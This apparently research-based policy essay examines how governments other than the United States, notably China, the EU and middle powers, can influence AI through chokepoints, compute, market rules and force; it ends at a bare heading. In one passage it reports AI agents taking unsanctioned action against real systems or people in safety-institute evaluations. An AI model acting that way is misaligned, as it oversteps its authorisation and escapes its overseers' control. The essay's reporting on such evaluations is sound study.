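# Which governments besides the United States could shape how AI turns out

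## How can a government outside the United States change what happens with AI?

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are American, and most of the computers they rely on are in the United States. But other governments can also influence AI. China has authority over its own AI developers. A few countries control machines or materials needed to make every advanced chip, and others regulate large markets, host data centres or decide how their armies use AI. How much each of these powers matters depends on how companies make AI and what they need from abroad.

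A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It can write, program, translate and interpret images, whereas older AI systems each did one of those jobs. European Union (EU) law calls a model that can do many different tasks a general-purpose AI model, and places duties on its provider. Lawmakers have tried to identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares two such thresholds. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 calls a model "frontier" only above 10^26. A model between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties without counting as "frontier" in California.

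### From minerals to users

Training a model and running it for users are separate stages. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training starts with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular work, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes a great many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and training and serving its users. A shortage of new chips would therefore limit both training and use, while a rule about what a company may offer customers in one country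 would mainly affect use.

Each AI model depends on a long supply chain. Refineries produce materials such as gallium. Chip plants print circuits on silicon, and they print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Other plants join the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside it and supplies it with data quickly. The finished chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. The chips provide AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same power. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and they may be on another continent. Developers can also use chips in a foreign data centre over a network without importing any,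 which is called remote access.

Some steps in this chain are chokepoints, meaning so few suppliers can perform them that losing one supplier stops the steps that follow. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each participant's percentage market share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, gallium production 9,804, and EUV machines the maximum 10,000. The usage figure is rough because it comes from a single routing platform, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The tightest chokepoints are far from the companies that get most of the attention, and several are outside the United States.

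Governments can't withhold an open-weight model once it has been released. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall it. Governments can still affect the chips that run it and punish misuse.

### The American position and the outcomes at stake

Washington's advantage is that several parts of this chain fall under US law. The five frontier developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) all belong to American companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States. The main chip designers are also American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the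 rest to Google and Amazon. The major exception is chip fabrication, since the same report notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Foreign governments might want to change at least five things, and influence over one does not guarantee influence over another. The most obvious is the pace of frontier development. Bengio and colleagues thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. Safety is a separate matter, since a developer's speed does not determine how careful it is. The dangers include AI systems that help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and systems that act outside anyone's control. Evidence of the last danger has become more concrete. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which Britain's AI Security Institute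 recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to put the combined American and Chinese share of frontier compute at about ninety percent. It finds that almost every other state gets its frontier AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. A state that loses this access may be worse off than one that never had it, because attackers would still have tools close to the frontier and its own defenders would not.

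AI is already used in war. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute also bears on who gains power, because that is partly a contest between states and companies. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states' access to models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

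### Six ways to act

The most direct method is to govern the developers. A government can require tests before release, forbid a product, or direct a company's research, but only if its courts can reach the company's staff and assets. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a state that hosts no frontier developer cannot regulate models at the stage when they are created.

A government can withhold an input that AI developers need without having any authority over them. It usually does this through an export control, a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu explains why the licence matters more than the price. When an input's price rises, the cost of the final product rises roughly in proportion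 to the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, tripling its price makes the chip 0.2 percent more expensive, which buyers would barely notice. But if the chip cannot work without the material, a complete cutoff stops production however much buyers would pay.

A government whose market has many rich customers can require AI companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. Each company then has to decide whether to change its model everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or leave. Few governments have done much of this. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that none of those jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

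Public money gives governments less influence over AI than it might seem, because private investment is so much larger. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. Land and electricity may give governments more influence. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated that a one-year delay would cost its owner over $500 million, enough to justify paying at least double American power prices to start a year sooner. A government that can quickly approve a site and connect it to the grid therefore has something valuable to offer data centre owners. Many governments instead spend on sovereign AI, meaning models, data or computing power that no foreign government can withdraw. *Artificial Intelligence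 as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) sets a more modest aim, the practical ability to change suppliers and keep essential services running through a disruption. That ability protects a country but does little to change what happens elsewhere.

A government can use or threaten force where its laws have no effect. It can bomb a data centre, blockade an island full of chip plants, or close a shipping lane. In April 2026, during the Iran war, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide growth of compute, though it could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Any government with an army also decides, without anyone's permission, which AI weapons to buy and how much human control to keep over them.

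Finally, a government can organise other states. It can host a summit, draft a treaty, found a network of testing institutes or persuade several supplier countries to adopt the same policy. Schwab and colleagues doubt that middle powers acting alone can write binding treaties that restrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the institutions and procedures to support such treaties. The value of organising other states depends on who joins, because an agreement among governments that have no developers and control no chokepoints doesn't give them any.

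### When is the effect comparable to that of US policy?

The US government can bind most frontier developers with a single rule, and no one else could quickly replace them. Another government could have an effect on that scale only if the answers to three questions favour it.

A government has leverage over frontier AI if developers need its consent or something it supplies. Much national AI policy doesn't create that leverage. A subsidised national model, for example, may be useful at home, but frontier development would go on without it.

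Almost any supplier can eventually be replaced, and using a chokepoint tends to speed up the replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that restrictions hurt at first because buyers cannot quickly approve new suppliers, and then encourage stockpiles, substitutes and rival industries. The delay varies widely. A new mine can take a decade or more from discovery to first production, on the figures that Akimitsu collects, whereas existing alumina refineries could recover gallium if their owners added the equipment. They have had little reason to, since cheap Chinese gallium drove earlier producers out of business. Even a short delay can matter a lot when the industry grows this fast. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so if all growth stopped for two years, the world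 would end up with roughly an eleventh of the compute that the trend would have delivered.

Washington can try to prevent a foreign government's action by offering money or protection, or by threatening tariffs, sanctions or the loss of American technology. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so it can often forbid a foreign company to sell them. Forcing a foreign government to allow a sale is harder. Export controls can only block sales, so Washington would have to use other kinds of pressure.

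An invented case shows how the three answers combine. Suppose that a single factory in a small country makes a coating that every plant needs to print advanced chips. The country's trade ministry refuses to license any exports until the leading AI developers accept outside safety tests. The world needs the coating to make new chips, but existing chips would keep working, along with every model already in service, so the ministry meets the first condition only in part. If the chip plants hold four months of stock and a rival firm needs eighteen months to make an acceptable substitute, the supply of new chips would stop for fourteen months. At the recent rate of growth, the world would end that period with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, a more drastic effect than all but a few American laws have had.

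If the factory depended on American spare parts, stood idle within six weeks without them, and was in a country defended by American troops, the ministry would probably give way long before the chip plants ran short, even though it controls the supply. If the country had its own spare parts and defences, refusing to ship could affect the pace of AI development as much as US policy does, for a little over a year. The ministry can stop shipments by itself, but it can't get the safety tests unless the developers agree to them, and they might drop the tests once the substitute arrives.

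### The European Union and the "middle powers"

The EU sets market rules much as a national government would, and its AI Act applies directly in the member states. Schwab and colleagues found that France and Germany have no binding domestic AI law that imposes duties concerning general-purpose models, and rely entirely on the EU's. The European AI Office also has enforcement powers, which only four of the 31 specialised AI bodies in their sample hold or would hold. Assessing France or Germany without the EU would therefore miss most of their legal power over AI companies. Looking only at the EU would also be a mistake, because member states keep control of their armies, most of their money and decisions on individual export licences. The AI Act also excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

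Countries that rank below the United States and China in AI but above most others are usually called "middle powers", though writers disagree about which countries qualify. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a commentary by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, applies the term to advanced economies that could find a niche or some leverage in a world that great AI powers dominate. It suggests the G20 group of large economies, minus the United States and China, as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues define middle powers by position instead of wealth, as countries that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives them some say in how companies deploy models. Their definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

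Both definitions classify some countries awkwardly. The G20 shorthand leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML have their headquarters, and the United Arab Emirates, which hosts large data centres. Under the definition by position, France qualifies because the estimated training compute of its developer Mistral is below California's threshold. One larger training run could disqualify France, even though it would still be far from equal to the United States. A looser definition avoids both problems by counting as a middle power any country other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or market size to influence AI. It includes countries with very different kinds of power, and meeting it does not show that a country would pass any part of the test.

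## How is AI capacity divided among countries?

Most careful estimates of AI compute put China a distant second to the United States. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate gives the United States 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022, China about 10 percent, and all other countries together about 18 percent. Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, and one popular ranking puts the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world and China seventh. The estimates differ mainly because people are counting different things.

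### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A data centre can be owned by a company from one country, located in a second and used by customers from a third. The American company Oracle has a site on the Indonesian island of Batam. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, lists it among the foreign sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Indonesia's government can refuse the site electricity, American courts can give Oracle orders, and the tenants decide what the chips compute. The site therefore counts as Indonesian by location, American by ownership and probably Chinese by use.

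Epoch AI's figures of 72 and 10 percent describe where chips are located. Epoch AI's *AI chips* says they come from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records can mislead because many chips cross borders inside other goods. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but reports only $40 billion of chip imports, about 3 percent of the world total. American factories make roughly another 10 percent, so many of the rest must arrive inside phones, computers and other equipment. AEI's calculation covers chips of every sort, but AI chips also travel inside finished servers, so counting only customs entries for bare chips would badly underestimate the American share.

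An older estimate of where AI capacity is located comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which lists about 500 systems found through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. When each system started up, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The United States had about 75 percent of the listed systems' combined performance and China 15 percent. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025 and describes Germany, Japan and France, once prominent in scientific supercomputing, as marginal.

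However, the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its compilers could easily miss unannounced data centres. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound. The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI reports, the world had less than a fifth as much compute in May 2025 as in October 2026.

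China's share is smaller when counted by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This nearly equals the share located in the United States, but the match is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad and that other owners hold some of the chips in the United States.

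Governments own little of this hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of its computing performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. A government that wants some control over the chips on its territory therefore usually has to regulate or pay a company.

Epoch AI's 5 percent leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging from Google's 5 million or so, which were roughly a quarter of the total. The Chinese companies' 5 percent was therefore about 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises China's share to about 8 percent.

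ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. That would be 14 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the larger total by April. One ChinaTalk author added up chips from every source, while another independently worked backwards from what China's models need for training and use. Their results nearly matched, which is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is only confident that the estimate is right to within an order of magnitude. In April it estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's supply, and by November, using a new model, it had lowered that to about a fifth.

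Rented chips matter more for frontier models than their one-fifth share suggests, because they tend to be in bigger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone used about that much at the end of 2025.

Even in the United States, most AI compute is used for things other than frontier development. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five American developers it tracks add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, around 30% of the world total. Much of the rest is used to choose ads and posts for social media users, run search engine features, or serve other cloud customers. A country could therefore have a sizable share of the world's AI chips without training any models near the frontier.

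The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of low-precision arithmetic by the H100's, but ChinaTalk notes that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute when measured by peak arithmetic, but Epoch AI cautions that rated speed may not match performance in practice. China's share of usable compute could therefore be lower than its share of H100-equivalents.

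### A ranking that counts data centres nobody has built

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, ranks the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million. It gives China 400,000. The ten countries in its table total about 79 million, but Epoch AI's count of worldwide chip sales had only just passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

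The UAE's entry looks wrong even without that comparison. TRG lists about 188,000 chips for the country, so each one would have to match 123 H100s. In Epoch AI's cluster data, which TRG used, Nvidia's much newer GB200 equals about two and a half H100s.

This is because Epoch AI's data lists planned sites alongside existing ones, and TRG added them together. Four planned sites account for 22.8 million of the UAE's 23.1 million. The largest, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, contributes 20 million. Epoch AI labels that number a very rough estimate based on the site's power supply and completion date. The data has no chip count for this campus or the next largest site, which is why the UAE appears to get so much computing power from so few chips.

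TRG also seems to have counted some sites more than once. The 5-gigawatt campus includes the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE project, which includes a 200-megawatt first phase, and all three have separate rows in the data. TRG's total of 6.4 gigawatts for the country is about the sum of those three rows and a smaller Microsoft site.

Planned sites also explain how four other countries came to rank above China:

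| Country | TRG Datacenters' total (million H100-equivalents) | Planned sites in Epoch AI's data (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

South Korea's planned total comes from a single 3-gigawatt project. Without its four planned sites, the UAE would have at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than TRG counts for China. The American total appears to include 20 million H100-equivalents for a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI itself rated "unlikely". China ranks low because outsiders know little about its plans, which is why the Federal Reserve's staff left it out of their own chart of planned capacity. TRG in effect compared what other countries hoped to have by about 2030 with an incomplete list of what China had already built.

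### Models, money and researchers

China looks much closer to the United States when analysts count models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, lists 104 new language models from the United States for 2024–25, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from Britain. A South Korean ministry, also citing Epoch AI, gives 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models for 2025. The totals differ, probably because they cover different periods, but both counts have about 1.7 American models for every Chinese one.

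These counts give a small model the same weight as the largest in the world. MUFG reports that American developers made 57 percent of the models it counted, but that about 70 percent of the most compute-intensive language models came from the United States. The counts also don't measure quality.

One common measure of model quality comes from Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a market commentary, reports that the best American model scored 1,503 there in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Arena's scores use a formula like the one for chess ratings, under which a 39-point gap means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Heffernan also cites a broader estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which puts the American lead at around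 six and a half months.

Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Heffernan, who draws on Stanford's 2026 index among other sources. But these figures leave out much of the money from China's government guidance funds, which invest on behalf of the state. They also mostly track what investors put into AI companies, so they miss what a firm such as Alibaba spends out of its own revenue.

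Capital spending by the big technology companies gives a more balanced picture than private investment. It is probably also a better guide to who is buying computing power, because private investment can pay for anything from salaries to advertising. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones $102 billion, a ratio of about seven and a half to one. The comparison is still imperfect, because the American companies spend some of the money abroad.

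Researchers are hard to assign to a country because many study in one and work in another. Studies of authors at leading AI conferences in the early 2020s found that China had educated more of the top researchers than any other country, but the largest share worked in the United States. Where researchers work is the better guide to which government can regulate their work today, though a country that educated many of them could build up its own laboratories if its graduates stayed or came home.

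China also leads in AI papers, citations and patents. Heffernan cites recent counts in which it received about 74 percent of the AI patents granted. But patent counts weight trivial and important inventions equally, and companies keep much of their frontier research secret.

Workforce figures can be even less reliable. TRG's table lists AI-related "engagement" as a share of employment, with 50 percent for South Korea and 0.14 percent for China. TRG says the Korean figure is the share of workers who use AI in some way. The Chinese figure almost certainly measures something else.

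### Powers that don't appear in these shares

A country's share of compute shows what it has already obtained, but not whether it could get more if a supplier refused to sell. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The Netherlands would rank very low in compute, models or investment, despite ASML's monopoly.

These figures also leave out the power to set market rules. Europe made only six of the 183 models in MUFG's count, but the EU can still set rules for companies that sell there.

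Military power is the hardest to judge from these figures. An army can buy a finished model or put small chips in drones without owning a large data centre. Pilz and colleagues also worked from public sources, so they would have had little chance of finding a secret data centre.

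## What can China's government do with its own AI industry?

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers close to the frontier, and they all answer to its government. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge, setting long-term strategy and steering private companies toward state goals. How much this control matters outside China depends on how good the companies' models are and whether the companies can get the chips to improve them.

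Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi are large companies that can pay for AI with money from online shopping, short videos, phones and cars. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are start-ups that do little except build models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and set off a panic on Wall Street in January 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. In January 2026, Zhipu became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

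Most Chinese developers publish their best models as open weights, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest ones closed. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American labs and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Beijing therefore doesn't depend on any one company, but it would have to restrain many of them to slow AI down.

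### How far behind are Chinese models?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, China seemed to have caught up. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web-page coding. It also placed above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40 percent less.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture. British and American testers had K3 attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully take over. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none. K3 did take over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts,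 so it could already threaten a small, badly defended company.

Developers' own results tend to overstate how good their models are. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model is about two months behind the best American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind according to CAISI (2026). DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Both models scored 96 percent or higher on public mathematics contests.

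CAISI combines its tests into a rating on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Claims that the gap is only about 3 percent are much less informative. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. The 2.7 percent figure appears to be the 39-point gap on Arena in March divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. But Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing which model users prefer, and the gap would then be 1.6 percent.

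On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months.

People often confuse the Chinese lag with the lag of open-weight models in general. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. The open-weight group would include an open model from Meta but not a closed one from Alibaba. Many of the best open models of 2026 have been Chinese, though, and CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it came out. The lag is therefore probably shorter more because it covers a different period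 than because open models from other countries are better. In cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the overall Chinese lag in mid-2026.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models may have grown since. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November and the best Chinese one 47, and that the lag could reach nine months. The top Chinese models have similar scores. Xiaomi said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on that index, just ahead of the best models from Zhipu and Moonshot.

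American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, this has helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Since November 19, a US rule has also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects that losing those chips entirely would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

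### Chips and money

Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100 chips in computing power and Huawei's would equal 880,000, just under 4 percent as much. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives a figure of 4 percent for 2026 and projects 2 percent for 2027.

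Huawei's share could fall because it is running out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Half use slower memory, and only 240,000 have HBM from Chinese factories. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

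Chinese HBM production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Together, these advantages would let Nvidia produce about 200 times as much computing power as Chinese HBM could support in 2026, and about 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

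The broker Bernstein forecasts that China could have more AI chips than it needs by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand*. But CFR expects the current shortage to get worse, because newer models need more compute. Moonshot is already looking for chips to rent in Europe because, according to The Business Times' source, the capacity available in China could not replace what it stands to lose.

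Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site's compute quadrupled between March and August 2026 to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, at a total cost of $6.4 billion. That is only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an actual H100 and its share of the server.

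Chinese developers have had trouble training models on domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei hardware, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

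China's AI companies are also short of money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu had revenue of just $105 million in 2025, though investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Revenue is low partly because Chinese companies charge low prices. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which several models built the same online coffee shop. It cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $48.99 with Fable 5. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so American companies can compete on price too.

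### How Beijing promotes AI

The AI Plus programme sets the general direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach over 70 percent adoption by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan endorse AI Plus and also call for "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. These documents show officials, state banks and state-owned companies what the leadership will reward, but they don't order any company to train a model.

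The government also funds the industry, through a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) set up in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) set up in 2025. The AI fund could pay for little more than one project the size of Horinger. Being refused state money would hurt a start-up but hardly affect Alibaba, which can draw on its own profits.

Electricity gives officials stronger control over training. Under a programme called East Data, West Compute, China has been moving computing work from its crowded eastern cities to western regions with plenty of power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025. Officials who control a site's grid connection can cut off its power, and few other sites could supply a training run that needs 100 megawatts. Qian, in *Why the US May Never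 Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that abundant power can help run inefficient chips and can't make up for the shortage of good ones.

Beijing also presses companies to buy Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that did so. The pressure seems to be helping Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, while shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China were stalled by regulatory uncertainty.

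Discouraging companies from buying H200 chips probably slows China's frontier training in the short run, which the government accepts in return for later independence. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could make before 2028 or 2029.

### What could stop a training run?

China's best-known AI rule, in force since August 2023, applies to products. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. To meet the assessment's technical standard, a model must, among other things, refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse, many of which are about politics. The regulator can keep a model off the Chinese market indefinitely. But the rule exempts AI that a company develops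 without offering it to the public, so a developer could train a far more capable model and use it internally without registering it.

The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, also don't affect training. They cover chatbots that act as companions. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents before the rules took effect, which shows how readily the largest companies will give up a product.

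The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers frontier risks such as loss of human control and help with weapons. The framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without penalty. China also has capable evaluators, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a network of institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association, but they have no legal power to stop a developer.

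Chinese models' behaviour suggests that none of this has made restricting dangerous skills a priority. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build working exploits when the task had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed exploit development too. These models are open-weight, so users can also remove their safeguards.

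But Beijing does not need a specific law to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start.

The ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because mining also needs warehouses full of chips and a lot of power. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of world mining fell from 44 percent to almost nothing between May and July 2021. By January 2022 it had recovered to about a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret. A frontier training run would be much harder to hide from the Chinese government, because miners could scatter their machines but a training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and analysts can find sites like Horinger in satellite images.

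Chinese officials could stop a large training run inside China by cutting its power or ordering the company's managers to end it. Pressing the company to buy domestic chips or refusing it state funds could only slow the run down. If the chips are in a rented data centre abroad, Beijing can't switch them off, but it could still give orders to the managers who rent them, most of whom are in China.

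### What does Beijing want?

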